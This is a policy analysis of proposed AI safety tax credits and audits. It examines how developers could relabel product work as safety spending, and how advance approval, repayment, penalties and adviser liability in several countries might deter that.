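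A job log can't show experiments that managers refused to allow, so a checker would need the compute requests and the replies to find them. At OpenAI, the quarterly budgets and flex decisions from July 2023 to May 2024 would probably settle most of the dispute over how much compute the team got. Managers made those decisions to run the company, so the records are less likely to be slanted in its favor than a summary written for senators.

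The checker should also talk to the researchers, who may know of experiments they never proposed because they expected a refusal. The researchers have to be able to speak safely. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. In its reply to the senators, the company promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

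Employees who report a company may have weak legal protection if it has broken only a voluntary promise. Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter that he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. They argue that ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Refusing to give a safety team its promised chips may well be legal. An employee who reported a false figure on a tax return would probably have firmer protection. The signatories also asked companies to set up an anonymous channel for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

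Developers could reasonably object to these checks, because a rival that saw a developer's total compute and project logs could learn a lot about its next model. The checker could prevent most of this by working inside the company and publishing only the percentages. But outsiders would then have to trust the checker, so it would matter a great deal who chose and paid the checker.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

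Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers, but the audits seem to cover safety practices rather than safety budgets. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits become mandatory in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York had already passed transparency laws for large AI developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither requires annual independent audits.

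Under the Illinois law, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces these risks, its cybersecurity and internal governance, its use of outside evaluators, and the dangers of using its own models internally. The summary also mentions reports before the release of new models, reports of serious safety incidents, and rules on auditors' access and the publication of their findings. It does not mention spending, staff numbers or compute.

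An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities without checking whether the tests used 1 percent of its compute or 10 percent. This is arguably the right priority for public safety, since whether a test works matters more than how much it costs. But a tax authority couldn't use the audit to verify a claim for safety spending. It would need a separate audit of costs, although the two auditors could share some evidence, such as the list of tests the developer ran.

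The law provides some of what a budget checker would need. According to Morrison Foerster, it creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety. A researcher might use these channels to report that managers had refused to provide compute for a test the company's framework required. It is less clear whether the law would protect someone who complained only that the company spent too small a share of its budget on safety.

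Skadden describes the audit as a check on developers' compliance. If a developer's framework set a minimum share of compute for safety, the auditor might have to check that too, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving the number out. The developer also hires its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in China's high-technology program.

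## How the proposed AI safety tax credits could be gamed

No country seems to offer a tax credit for AI safety work yet, but two American proposals are detailed enough to examine for weak points. The first would pay developers 25 percent of their safety spending, and one of its conditions could make it very profitable to relabel a small amount of product work. The second would take money back from developers whose systems cause serious harm, but this would do little to stop relabeling. Even so, a government might lose a lot of money to false claims and still get research worth the price.

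### A credit or an exemption

The first proposal, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on safety than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. Axios reported that the group began urging Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget bill. The law Congress passed in July contained no such credit.

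A 25 percent credit on $40 million of spending lowers a developer's tax by $10 million. But in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of its proposal, Haykel describes an exemption for $10 million of income instead. His hypothetical developer, Matrix, has $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying spending. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the exemption saves Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar of safety spending rather than 25.

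Haykel also suggests that developers with losses could receive the credit in cash or transfer it to another company. This makes more sense for a true credit than for an exemption, which is worth nothing to a company with no taxable income.

### Just above last year's spending

In the Matrix example, a developer qualifies only if its safety spending has grown, but the benefit is a share of all its safety spending. A developer that spent $40 million last year and $39 million this year gets nothing. If it relabels $1.1 million of product work as safety, it reports $40.1 million and gets a credit on the whole amount, worth about $10 million, or about $9 for each relabeled dollar. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 20 percent of the benefit, the developer could spend $8 disguising each relabeled dollar and still gain on average.

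This is a notch, like the thresholds where Chinese firms bunched. The table compares three versions of the incentive for a developer that spent $40 million last year.

| Safety spending reported this year | Credit on all spending | Exemption, as in the Matrix example | Credit on the increase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $40.1 million | $10.03 million | $2.11 million | $25,000 |
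| $60 million | $15 million | $3.15 million | $5 million |

The developer could also qualify by spending another $1.1 million on real safety research. That would cost it about $870,000 after the usual tax deduction, which is little compared with $10 million. A developer that notices the shortfall in June might well do the research, but one that notices in December has hardly any time left, and relabeling is easier. In both cases, nearly all of the $10 million pays for research the developer was doing anyway, an outcome Haykel says the growth condition would prevent.

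A credit on the increase alone has no notch, and relabeling can backfire. Suppose the same developer's real safety spending rises to $42 million next year. If it relabeled nothing this year, next year's increase is $3 million and the credit is $750,000. If it relabeled $1.1 million this year, next year's increase is measured from $40.1 million instead of $39 million, so the increase is $1.9 million and the credit is $475,000. Relabeling therefore gains the developer $25,000 in the first year and loses it $275,000 in the second. To avoid that loss, it would have to relabel another $1.1 million in the second year.

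The rising bar is a much weaker deterrent when the credit covers all spending, because any increase is enough to qualify. A developer that cut its real spending from $40 million to $39 million and kept it there could relabel $1.1 million in the first year and increase that amount by $100,000 each year. Over the ten years of the credit, it would relabel $15.5 million and collect about $101 million.

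A developer could also move payments between years. If its spending alternates between $30 million and $50 million a year, a credit on the increase over the previous year pays it $5 million every second year, while a rival that spends a steady $40 million gets nothing. Salaries are hard to shift between years, but a developer can choose when to buy outside tests. Comparing each year's spending with the highest of the previous three years would remove most of the gain.

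Developers could also understate the first year's baseline, because they have not had to report their safety spending before. If a developer leaves $10 million of old safety work out of the baseline and includes the same work afterwards, a credit on the increase pays it an extra $2.5 million. An auditor would have to reconstruct the earlier year's spending to find the omission.

Fast-growing developers would probably meet the condition every year without these tricks. For them, relabeling would earn the ordinary 25 cents per dollar. The notch matters most for developers whose safety budgets are flat or shrinking, which is also where the credit's influence is most needed.

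The LessWrong forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* considers a different incentive, an extra deduction worth half of a safety researcher's salary. It suggests a spending minimum to stop companies from claiming the deduction without changing their budgets, but this would create a notch too. The post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits.

### Ordinary work in eight areas

Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight areas of qualifying research. The right-hand column below gives examples of ordinary work that a developer could try to claim under each.

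| Area | What it covers | Ordinary work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Oversight and risk management | Preparing reports that state law already requires |
| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorized access | Adding a second login step to customer accounts |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Keeping a chatbot online when a data center fails |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Improving a chatbot's Portuguese |
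| AI alignment | Making systems align with human values | Training a chatbot to give answers that users like |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | Displaying links to sources beside an answer |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Deleting customers' data on request |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Testing where to put a button |

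The Portuguese example fits even better under Haykel's definition of fairness as making sure all users enjoy comparable benefits. Almost any improvement for a neglected group of customers would further that goal.

The word "research" would exclude some of this work, depending on how the Treasury defined it. If the Treasury borrowed the four-part test from the existing research credit, deleting customer data would fail because it involves no process of experimentation. But the existing credit also excludes surveys and social science, so the same test would reject much genuine research on governance and on how people work with AI. The Treasury would need a new definition for those areas, where ordinary office work is easiest to relabel.

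The growth condition would not exclude relabeled work. If a developer relabeled $60 million of privacy compliance, usability and account security as AI safety spending in the credit's first year, it would collect $15 million, unless the government also made the developer add those categories to its baseline, as the existing research credit does.

Some of the work that qualifies for the credits could also help a developer avoid other laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) examines how techniques that companies present as improving safety, privacy or fairness can also help them get around existing rules or influence future ones. For example, a developer might process customers' messages in a way it calls anonymous, then argue that it no longer needs customers' consent to train on the messages. The data privacy category could cover the engineering even if customers ended up with less control over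 their data.

More companies and lawmakers would find something to support in the wide list. One reader of the forum post expected Congress to broaden any safety credit to subjects such as racial bias, which the group's proposal already includes. A shorter list would be easier to police but might win fewer votes.

### Papers and safety plans

Haykel argues that the publication rule would give outsiders an easy way to judge whether the credit promotes meaningful research. The rule would expose some bad claims. A developer that spent $5 million on deleting customer data would struggle to write a paper about its findings, and experts might notice if a paper on "alignment" was really about making a chatbot more entertaining.

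But a paper seldom reports what the work cost. A developer could publish a sound $200,000 study and claim $5 million for it, and outside readers could not find out, because American tax returns are confidential. The government could fix this by making developers publish the amount claimed for each paper. A reader who knew that an experiment used eight chips for a week could then question a $5 million claim.

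Readers may also trust the label too easily. Ren and colleagues observe that people often assume research is relevant to safety when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. A developer could exploit this by having its safety team publish product research. The proposal also allows developers to remove sensitive details from their papers, which is sensible for research on weapons but gives a developer with a weak result an excuse to omit the details that would expose its weakness. Haykel leaves the standards for publication to the Treasury and the IRS.

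The requirement for a public safety plan would exclude very few large developers. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such plans, and the Illinois law will require these plans from January 2027. A plan describes how a developer intends to manage risk, so it does little to establish whether a particular engineer's salary qualifies for the credit.

### Taking the credit back after an accident

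The second proposal comes from law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on safety, because the companies keep the profits while society bears the worst risks. They propose a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and public safety programs funded by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Their 2025 draft also listed escalating tax penalties as a separate measure, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*.

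Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the qualifying spending would include alignment and interpretability research, tests against malicious attacks, and staff training in secure design. A developer would have to return its tax benefits if its systems later caused significant safety failures.

This repayment rule gives developers a reason to avoid accidents, but it doesn't distinguish a relabeled claim from an honest one. Suppose two developers each receive $10 million. One does the safety research, which lowers its chance of a serious failure from 5 to 4 percent, while the other relabels product work and stays at 5 percent. Their expected repayments are $400,000 and $500,000, so the rule saves the honest developer only $100,000, and that developer has also paid for the research. If it has a serious failure anyway, it loses the whole credit, while the other developer may keep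 the money. The rule also gives both of them a reason to hide accidents or blame their customers.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recognize the danger of safety-washing. An automatically generated summary of their draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), on Arbel's website lists three responses: relying on the IRS's experience with research claims, requiring detailed documentation and using emerging industry benchmarks. Arbel adds that the draft includes attestation and audit mechanisms.

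Of the three safeguards, documentation would help most, if it were written at the time of the work. In the American court cases, whether a claim was upheld often depended on such records. The IRS's experience is less useful than it was because the agency has lost many of the engineers who could judge technical claims. Benchmarks are the weakest safeguard, and Arbel himself acknowledges that many safety benchmarks track capabilities.

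Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and narrow them as the field matures. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favor capabilities work in the meantime. That is a fair point, but an auditor can verify that a developer paid for a training course without knowing whether the course made any system safer. Narrowing the categories later would also be hard, because companies that relied on the broad ones would lobby to keep them.

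The customer incentive would be harder to game by relabeling because it depends on what customers buy. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent credit on each token (the small unit of text by which many AI companies charge) used on services with a safety certificate. A company that spent $1 million on a certified service would get a $100,000 credit. Much would depend on the certificate. The developer could also raise the price of the service and keep part of the benefit.

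### How much leakage is tolerable

Arbel thinks the incentives have "positive expected value, with little downside." His model is the American tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, he argues, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and hundreds of such drugs later won approval. A safety credit could similarly influence a research director deciding which team gets the next cluster of chips. The comparison is limited because drug development has clear regulatory endpoints and AI safety has no equivalent yet, as Narotzki also points out.

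*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the usual spillover argument for research subsidies to exploratory safety research, which also has large fixed costs. The argument is strongest for work on entirely new ways to build safe systems. It is weaker for small refinements to existing products, because a developer can sell those refinements, but both proposals could cover them too.

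Relabeling raises the price the government pays for additional safety research. Hall and van Reenen concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to about a dollar of additional research. If safety research responds the same way and every claim is honest, the government pays about $1 for each extra dollar of it. By a rough calculation, the price rises to about $1.33 if a quarter of the claimed spending is relabeled, which is close to the British and Chinese estimates, and to about $2 if half is. A government that believes safety research is worth several times its cost should still accept those prices, unless it could fund the same research for less through grants.

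The calculation assumes that developers relabel in addition to doing research. In the notch example, relabeling replaces research, since the developer no longer needs to restore its safety budget to $40 million. A shortage of safety researchers could raise the price further, because part of the money would go to higher pay.

A tax credit for relabeled product work is in effect a general subsidy to whichever developer claims it, and it could also do harm if it helped developers build more capable systems. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, cheaper computing improves safety only if safety responds more strongly to extra computing than performance does. Subsidizing a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidizing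 one that is only somewhat more concerned can often make things worse.

At the scale of these examples, this danger is small. The $15 million a developer might collect for ordinary work is less than 0.1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. Arbel also argues that the incentives to invest in capabilities are already saturated, in which case most of the leaked money would end up as profit. False reassurance may be a bigger danger. If a developer's reported safety spending rises from $40 million to $100 million because it has relabeled its privacy and usability work, lawmakers may conclude that the credit has succeeded and that stricter rules are unnecessary. Arbel seems to overlook this risk in claiming that there is little downside.

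### Safety research that already earns a credit

Another objection is that the United States already subsidizes most safety research. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that the country's general research deduction and research credit saved companies more than $100 billion in 2021. An experiment testing whether a model deceives its users relies on computer science, starts from uncertainty and compares alternatives, so it should pass the credit's four-part test fairly easily. A developer with no tax to pay can carry an unused credit forward for up to 20 years, according to the Compute Law Blog.

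The existing credit excludes some safety work, such as many tests of models already on sale. Developers are also seeking clearer treatment of their computing costs. In *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, Leahey supports OpenAI's request that the Treasury update the rule on rented computers, and suggests the test should be who owns the machines in substance. Such a rule would help both safety and capabilities research.

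That is also the best answer to the objection, because a general credit doesn't make safety cheaper relative to capabilities. If a developer gets 7 percent back on both, a $1 million project costs it $930,000 either way. An additional 25 percent credit for safety lowers the cost of a safety project to $680,000. If the aim is to change how developers divide their budgets, only the safety credit helps.

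Relabeling would be easier if developers could combine the safety credit with the ordinary research credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation intends its credit to complement existing research incentives, which suggests that a developer could claim both for the same project. A developer that has documented a product experiment for the ordinary credit already has the payslips, computing logs and evidence of uncertainty. It would only have to argue that the experiment was about safety to collect another 25 percent.

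### Bills in Congress

The bills before Congress in 2026 took other approaches. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. If the act passed, these companies would already have to write the safety plan that the 25 percent credit requires.

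The AI tax credits in other bills are for training workers. The AI Workforce Training Act would pay 30 percent of an employer's costs of teaching staff about AI, including AI ethics, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. An employer could relabel ordinary staff training as AI training, but the cap would limit its gain to $2.5 million a year per thousand employees. Neither safety proposal has a comparable limit in its published outline. A bill from Rep. Lieu's office contains a credit for cybersecurity education. This appears to be the credit that the American Action Forum, a think tank, describes as covering 50 percent of the cost of training employees.

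The political case for a safety credit has changed too. Arbel and Axios both presented incentives as more realistic than regulation, partly because Republicans were reluctant to pass new rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. Lawmakers may therefore be more willing to impose requirements. The president could veto either requirements or a tax credit, but the credit would still have a procedural advantage in Congress. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that major tax legislation can pass with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

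Faivre and Cen focus mainly on taxing AI companies, an idea several senators have taken up. They point out that utilities already measure data centers' electricity use, though it is harder to separate AI from other uses. Congress might want to exempt safety work from such a tax, which would give developers the same reason to relabel spending as a credit would. With a 10 percent tax on computing costs and an exemption for safety experiments, a developer would save $100,000 for every $1 million of product training it labeled as safety.

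## Advance approval, repayment and penalties

A government with an AI safety credit could require approval before it pays, recover the money when a claim turns out to be wrong, or also fine the claimant. Governments already do all three for ordinary research incentives. Advance approval keeps out projects that are plainly not research, but it misses exaggerated hours on real projects. Repayment and fines deter little when the tax authority catches few relabeled claims. With only a handful of developers, a government could check every claim every year, but its reviewers would still have to recognize relabeled product work.

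### Approval in the Netherlands and Norway

The main Dutch research incentive, the WBSO, lowers the payroll tax that a company remits for its employees. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency decides which projects qualify, and accepts technical scientific research and the development of technically new products, production processes and software. According to a parliamentary paper covering 2001 to 2005 on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, companies submit their projects beforehand, record their hours, and receive the benefit only for hours they actually work.

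Suppose the pump maker gets approval for 2,000 hours of work on its new seal, but its engineers record only 1,500. It receives the benefit for 1,500 hours. Advance approval lets the agency turn down a restaurant's recipe project before paying anything. But if the pump maker's engineers spent 500 of the recorded hours installing pumps, the agency couldn't tell from the application, because the seal project is real.

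In the UK's small-company scheme, claims involving no research made up roughly 60 percent of the incorrect relief in 2021 to 2022. Advance approval might have stopped many of these, although some agents would have learned to write better applications. Most of the rest came from companies that did some research but claimed too much, which approval does much less to prevent.

The Dutch therefore also audit companies afterwards. The agency carried out 5,178 audits from 2018 to 2022, according to Brouwer, de Jong and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluatie Wet Bevordering Speur- en Ontwikkelingswerk (WBSO) 2018*. That is roughly one audit a year for every 20 of the scheme's users, who number about 20,000. A quarter of the audits of hours and wages led to a correction, as did 40 percent of the audits of other costs. These are shares of audits, not of money, so they can't be compared with HMRC's error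 rates. But they show that claims still need checking after an agency has approved the project.

The reviews are cheap. The agency spent between €17.5 million and €20.1 million a year on the scheme, an average of 1.4 percent of its budget. That is about €1,000 per user, enough for a few hours of a specialist's time but too little for a close study of a company's technology.

Applying has also become easier. A company can now apply up to four times a year, and the government has dropped a one-month waiting period. Most users spend less than 100 hours a year on the scheme, and 82 percent of those surveyed said the benefit justified the effort. But some companies stop applying after a refusal, and others find the agency's assessments inconsistent. About a third of users thought the scheme was a poor fit for open, digital projects. They complained mostly about software, where teams change their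 plans as they go and the meaning of "technically new" is unclear.

Brouwer and colleagues estimate that each euro of tax relief produced €0.41 of additional research that meets the WBSO's definition, or €0.81 if research outside the definition also counts. The increase in wage costs came from more hours, not higher pay. But companies report those hours themselves, so relabeled installation work that passed the audits would presumably count as additional research.

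The evaluation also found a growing gap between what companies call research and what the WBSO accepts. If companies have been calling more ordinary work research, the gap suggests that reviewers are catching it. But if research itself has changed, with more of it happening in software, reviewers may be rejecting real research. Brouwer and colleagues recommend comparing the excluded spending with the OECD's definition to find out which explanation is right.

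Advance approval does little to stop companies from correctly claiming research they would have done anyway. Only about 9 percent of the €5.9 billion that companies spent each year on approved research was additional, and the rest might have happened without the incentive.

Norway's scheme, SkatteFUNN, works similarly. The Research Council of Norway approves projects, and the tax authority handles the credit. Brouwer and colleagues report that the Norwegian scheme has low running costs and produces more research per unit of tax relief than the Dutch one. They warn that such comparisons are uncertain because the methods and companies differ, so Norway's better result is weak evidence about the effect of advance approval.

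China shows that firms can relabel a good deal of spending even when they need official approval. HMRC's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* (2025), a consultation document, lists China with the Netherlands and Norway among 17 countries that require approval from a ministry or agency. Firms also need certification to get the InnoCom tax rate, yet Chen and colleagues estimated that firms moving up to the threshold relabeled about a quarter of their reported research. Certifying a company as innovative is a much looser check than approving a project.

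### Why British companies rarely ask first

The UK has had voluntary approval for years, but few companies use it. Small companies claiming for the first time can describe their work to HMRC and receive "advance assurance", which gives them some protection from checks for three years if they do what they described. In 2023 to 2024, around 80 of about 11,500 eligible companies applied (0.7 percent).

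HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025) summarizes 110 responses to its consultation. Companies and advisers said that businesses avoided seeking advance approval because the process was slow, the feedback was vague and the eligibility rules were narrow. Some clients also feared that applying would invite scrutiny. That fear is reasonable, because applying gives HMRC a chance to say no, while a company that simply claimed in 2023 to 2024 had about a five-in-six chance of avoiding a check.

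A voluntary system also tends to attract companies that are unlikely to be relabeling. An honest company with a difficult project has a reason to apply, but an agent selling claims to restaurants does not. HMRC made this point and added that a wholly voluntary service could make matters worse, because staff would spend time reassuring compliant companies instead of investigating risky ones. A company that is refused advance approval can still file the claim.

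HMRC considered making approval compulsory in sectors with many incorrect claims, but said that full assurance for everyone was "not feasible" with its limited staff and expertise. Tax Adviser's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* reports that the Chartered Institute of Taxation questioned what compulsory approval would add, because new claimants already have to notify HMRC before they claim. HMRC could make better use of those notices at lower cost. This is a good objection for the UK, though a notice only alerts HMRC to a claim and doesn't require anyone to judge the project.

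The government eventually chose another voluntary service. The pilot runs from May 2026 to May 2027, according to Buzzacott's *New targeted R&D advance assurance pilot* (2026). HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas* explains that companies can ask whether a project is research, whether foreign spending counts, which party can claim for contracted work, or whether the payroll cap applies. HMRC aims to answer within 40 days. A company that is refused can't appeal or apply again, but it can still claim the relief.

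The pilot would be of little use to a large AI developer even if it covered safety work. Large companies can't apply, and each application covers one project and one question. A developer running hundreds of experiments might finish many of them before the 40 days ended.

### What repayment does to honest claimants

If the authority pays first and checks later, it can demand the money back. HMRC can generally look back four years, or up to 20 for the worst behavior. After the normal period for opening a check ends, it can still issue an assessment if its officers could not reasonably have known about the error from the information they had. A company that described its work fully therefore has more protection than one that hid the weak points.

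Repayment is necessary but a poor deterrent on its own. Without a penalty, *f* = 0 in the formula for when relabeling pays, so the firm's expected gain is *s*(1 − *p*) minus the cost of disguise. If disguise is free, the gain is positive at any detection rate below 100 percent. Charging interest changes this only slightly, since the firm has had the use of the money.

When the rules are unclear, the threat of repayment can discourage real research more than it discourages relabeling. Suppose a project costs £100, will earn the company £90 and qualifies for £16.20 of credit, for a gain of £6.20. If there is a 40 percent chance that HMRC later reads the definition more narrowly and takes the credit back, the expected credit falls to £9.72. The project then loses 28 pence on average, so a company that looks only at expected profit drops it. A company that relabels £100 of ordinary spending faces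 the same risk but still expects to gain £9.72, because it was going to spend the £100 anyway.

Uncertainty about what qualifies can last for years. In the United States, the dispute over J.G. Boswell's crop trials reached the Tax Court in 2019. Roberson and colleagues recount that the court decided in 2022 that it needed a trial to separate research on products from research on production processes. That trial was held three years later. Until then, a grower planning new crop trials could not know whether the full cost or only the extra cost would qualify. An AI developer could face similar uncertainty if officials decided, years after it had filed its claim, that training with human feedback was product work.

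A government can limit this harm by applying new interpretations only to future claims and by making old claims easy to correct. The UK opened a disclosure facility for research claims in 2024. According to Mondaq, it has also published draft legislation that would require taxpayers to correct an error once they know about it. HMRC could then treat a company's silence as deliberate. It could also order a company to review one position without opening a full investigation, which would be useful when officials doubt a single category in a long list of safety work.

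### How high a penalty would have to be

In the UK, the maximum penalty is 30 percent of the tax at stake for carelessness, 70 percent for a deliberate error and 100 percent for a deliberate error that the company concealed. Companies that admit the error pay less. In the US, the civil penalty is 20 percent of the underpaid tax for negligence or a substantial understatement, and 75 percent for fraud. A firm that claims too large a refund without reasonable cause must also pay 20 percent of the excess.

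The table applies the formula to these rates. It assumes that disguise costs nothing and that the firm cares only about expected money.

| Conduct | Highest penalty | Detection needed before relabeling stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| US, negligence or excessive refund claim | 20% | 83% |
| UK, careless | 30% | 77% |
| UK, deliberate | 70% | 59% |
| US, civil fraud | 75% | 57% |
| UK, deliberate and concealed | 100% | 50% |

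HMRC checked 17 percent of claims in 2023 to 2024. If that were the chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about 490 percent of the benefit for false claims to lose money on average. That is almost five times the highest British rate.

But 17 percent is the share of claims that HMRC checked, not the chance that it caught an incorrect one. About 77 percent of the checks led to a correction, so HMRC corrected roughly 13 percent of all claims. If half of all claims contained an error, as in the random sample of small companies two years earlier, HMRC caught about a quarter of the incorrect claims. The penalty would then have to exceed about 290 percent. If the error rate had fallen since that sample, HMRC caught a larger share and a lower penalty would be enough. The 17 percent also excludes the largest businesses, because HMRC reviews all of their claims.

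Very high penalties would also deter honest firms. Suppose an honest developer sees a 10 percent chance that an auditor will wrongly reject its safety claim and penalize it. With a 490 percent penalty, it expects to lose 59 percent of the credit. Many developers would not claim, and those that did might choose projects that sounded like safety work over more useful ones that were harder to explain.

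Smaller penalty increases achieve little when detection is rare. With a 25 percent credit and a 17 percent chance of detection, raising the penalty from 20 to 100 percent lowers the most a firm can profitably spend on disguise from about 20 cents to 16.5 cents per dollar relabeled.

### Making advisers liable

Penalties on companies do little to change advisers' incentives, since an adviser on commission can profit from a claim that later fails. In the United States, an adviser who prepares a return with an unreasonable position owes $1,000 or half of the fee, whichever is more. An adviser who charges $100,000 for each such claim would keep $50,000 per claim even if the IRS caught every one, unless the client recovered the fee. For willful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to $5,000 or three-quarters of the fee, whichever is more. If the definition of eligible work is vague enough, the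 position may not count as unreasonable.

The UK is going further, with new rules on "sanctionable conduct" by advisers that took effect in April 2026. Mondaq reports that the government began consulting that summer on making it a crime to recklessly make untrue statements about direct taxes, where the existing threshold is dishonesty. The proposed offense could cover any statement a taxpayer or adviser makes to HMRC, not only those on a tax return.

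The change would matter most for people who avoid finding out whether a claim is true. An agent who has never visited a restaurant may not know whether its chef does research, which makes dishonesty hard to prove, but certifying the claim anyway could be reckless.

At an AI developer, the person signing might be a tax director who accepts a team's statement that 60 percent of its work was safety research. If she could be prosecuted for not checking, she would have a strong reason to ask for the computing logs, and the company couldn't treat her risk of prosecution as a business expense. But she might also leave out real safety work that she couldn't verify. A developer with a written legal opinion that human feedback training counts as safety work would probably not be reckless, so the offense would do little about the disputes over definitions that involve the most money.

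### Reviewing developers who know more than the reviewer

HMRC rejected compulsory approval for everyone because it receives tens of thousands of research claims a year and has few specialists. That argument is much weaker for an AI safety credit that perhaps ten large developers would claim. A government could require all of them to seek approval and could audit each one every year.

The cost would be modest. If each developer claimed $50 million of safety spending at a 25 percent rate, the credits would total $125 million a year. Spending 1.4 percent of that on administration, as the Dutch do, would pay for three or four experts at $500,000 each. Spending 5 percent would pay for about a dozen, or roughly one per developer.

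Annual audits would also make penalties much more effective. Suppose the auditors examine every claim and recognize 60 percent of the relabeled spending. With a 20 percent penalty, a developer expects to lose 72 percent of what it gains from relabeling, so relabeling still pays if disguising the spending costs less than 7 cents per dollar. With a 100 percent penalty, it expects to lose 120 percent, so relabeling doesn't pay even if the disguise is free. With the earlier detection rate of 17 percent, the same increase in the penalty made hardly any difference.

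Auditors would find it difficult to recognize 60 percent of relabeled spending, though. The developers employ many of the people best able to judge whether an experiment concerns safety, and can pay them more than a tax authority can. Several respondents to HMRC's consultation complained that its caseworkers lacked technical knowledge. HMRC has a panel of outside experts, but it doesn't assess individual claims. The IRS used to send cases about companies' internal software to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, but Roberson and colleagues report that the referrals stopped after the government canceled contracts in 2025. If auditors recognized only 30 percent of relabeled spending, even a 100 percent penalty would let the developer keep 40 percent of its gain.

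Reviewers would also have to decide how precisely a developer should describe its plans. A description such as "testing whether model X lies about its training data" is easy to judge, but the team may be working on another question within a month. A broader description, such as "research on honesty", stays accurate all year but could also cover work on making a chatbot cite its sources. Developers would prefer the broader description, partly because a precise one could reveal unreleased methods if it leaked.

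Some existing arrangements for ordinary research would fit better than the British pilot. Australian companies can get an advance finding that covers the current year and the next two. In the United States, a company can negotiate a prefiling agreement with the IRS for the current year and up to four more, and some large companies can have their returns audited before they file. The larger businesses that answered HMRC's consultation also saw value in discussing complex projects early.

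But five years is too long for AI. Techniques that are research today may be routine in two years, and Stanford's overhead agreements show how hard it can be for a government to get money back after accepting a generous formula. A one-year agreement would be safer. It could settle which purposes count as safety and exclude the main training run, without approving individual experiments. Each quarter, reviewers inside the company could compare a random sample of computing jobs with the agreed purposes, while the people who ran the jobs still remember why they ran them.

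This would give the reviewer an easier question, though the developer would still have more expertise. A reviewer has to know the field to judge whether a training method advances it, but can often tell from a job's code and the plan behind it whether the job tested for deception or measured how much users liked the answers. Jobs that did both would still need a rule agreed in advance.

The arrangement works only if there are few claimants. If any company could claim, agents would soon offer the credit to businesses that had added a chatbot to their websites, and the government could again check only a fraction of the claims. It could limit the number of claimants by requiring a minimum of, say, $10 million of safety spending. The UK once had a £25,000 minimum for its small-company research relief, and when HMRC asked about bringing one back, some respondents warned that companies would inflate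 their costs to reach it. A $10 million minimum would tempt a developer with $9.5 million of safety spending to do the same. It would also exclude small laboratories that do only safety research, though grants might suit them better.
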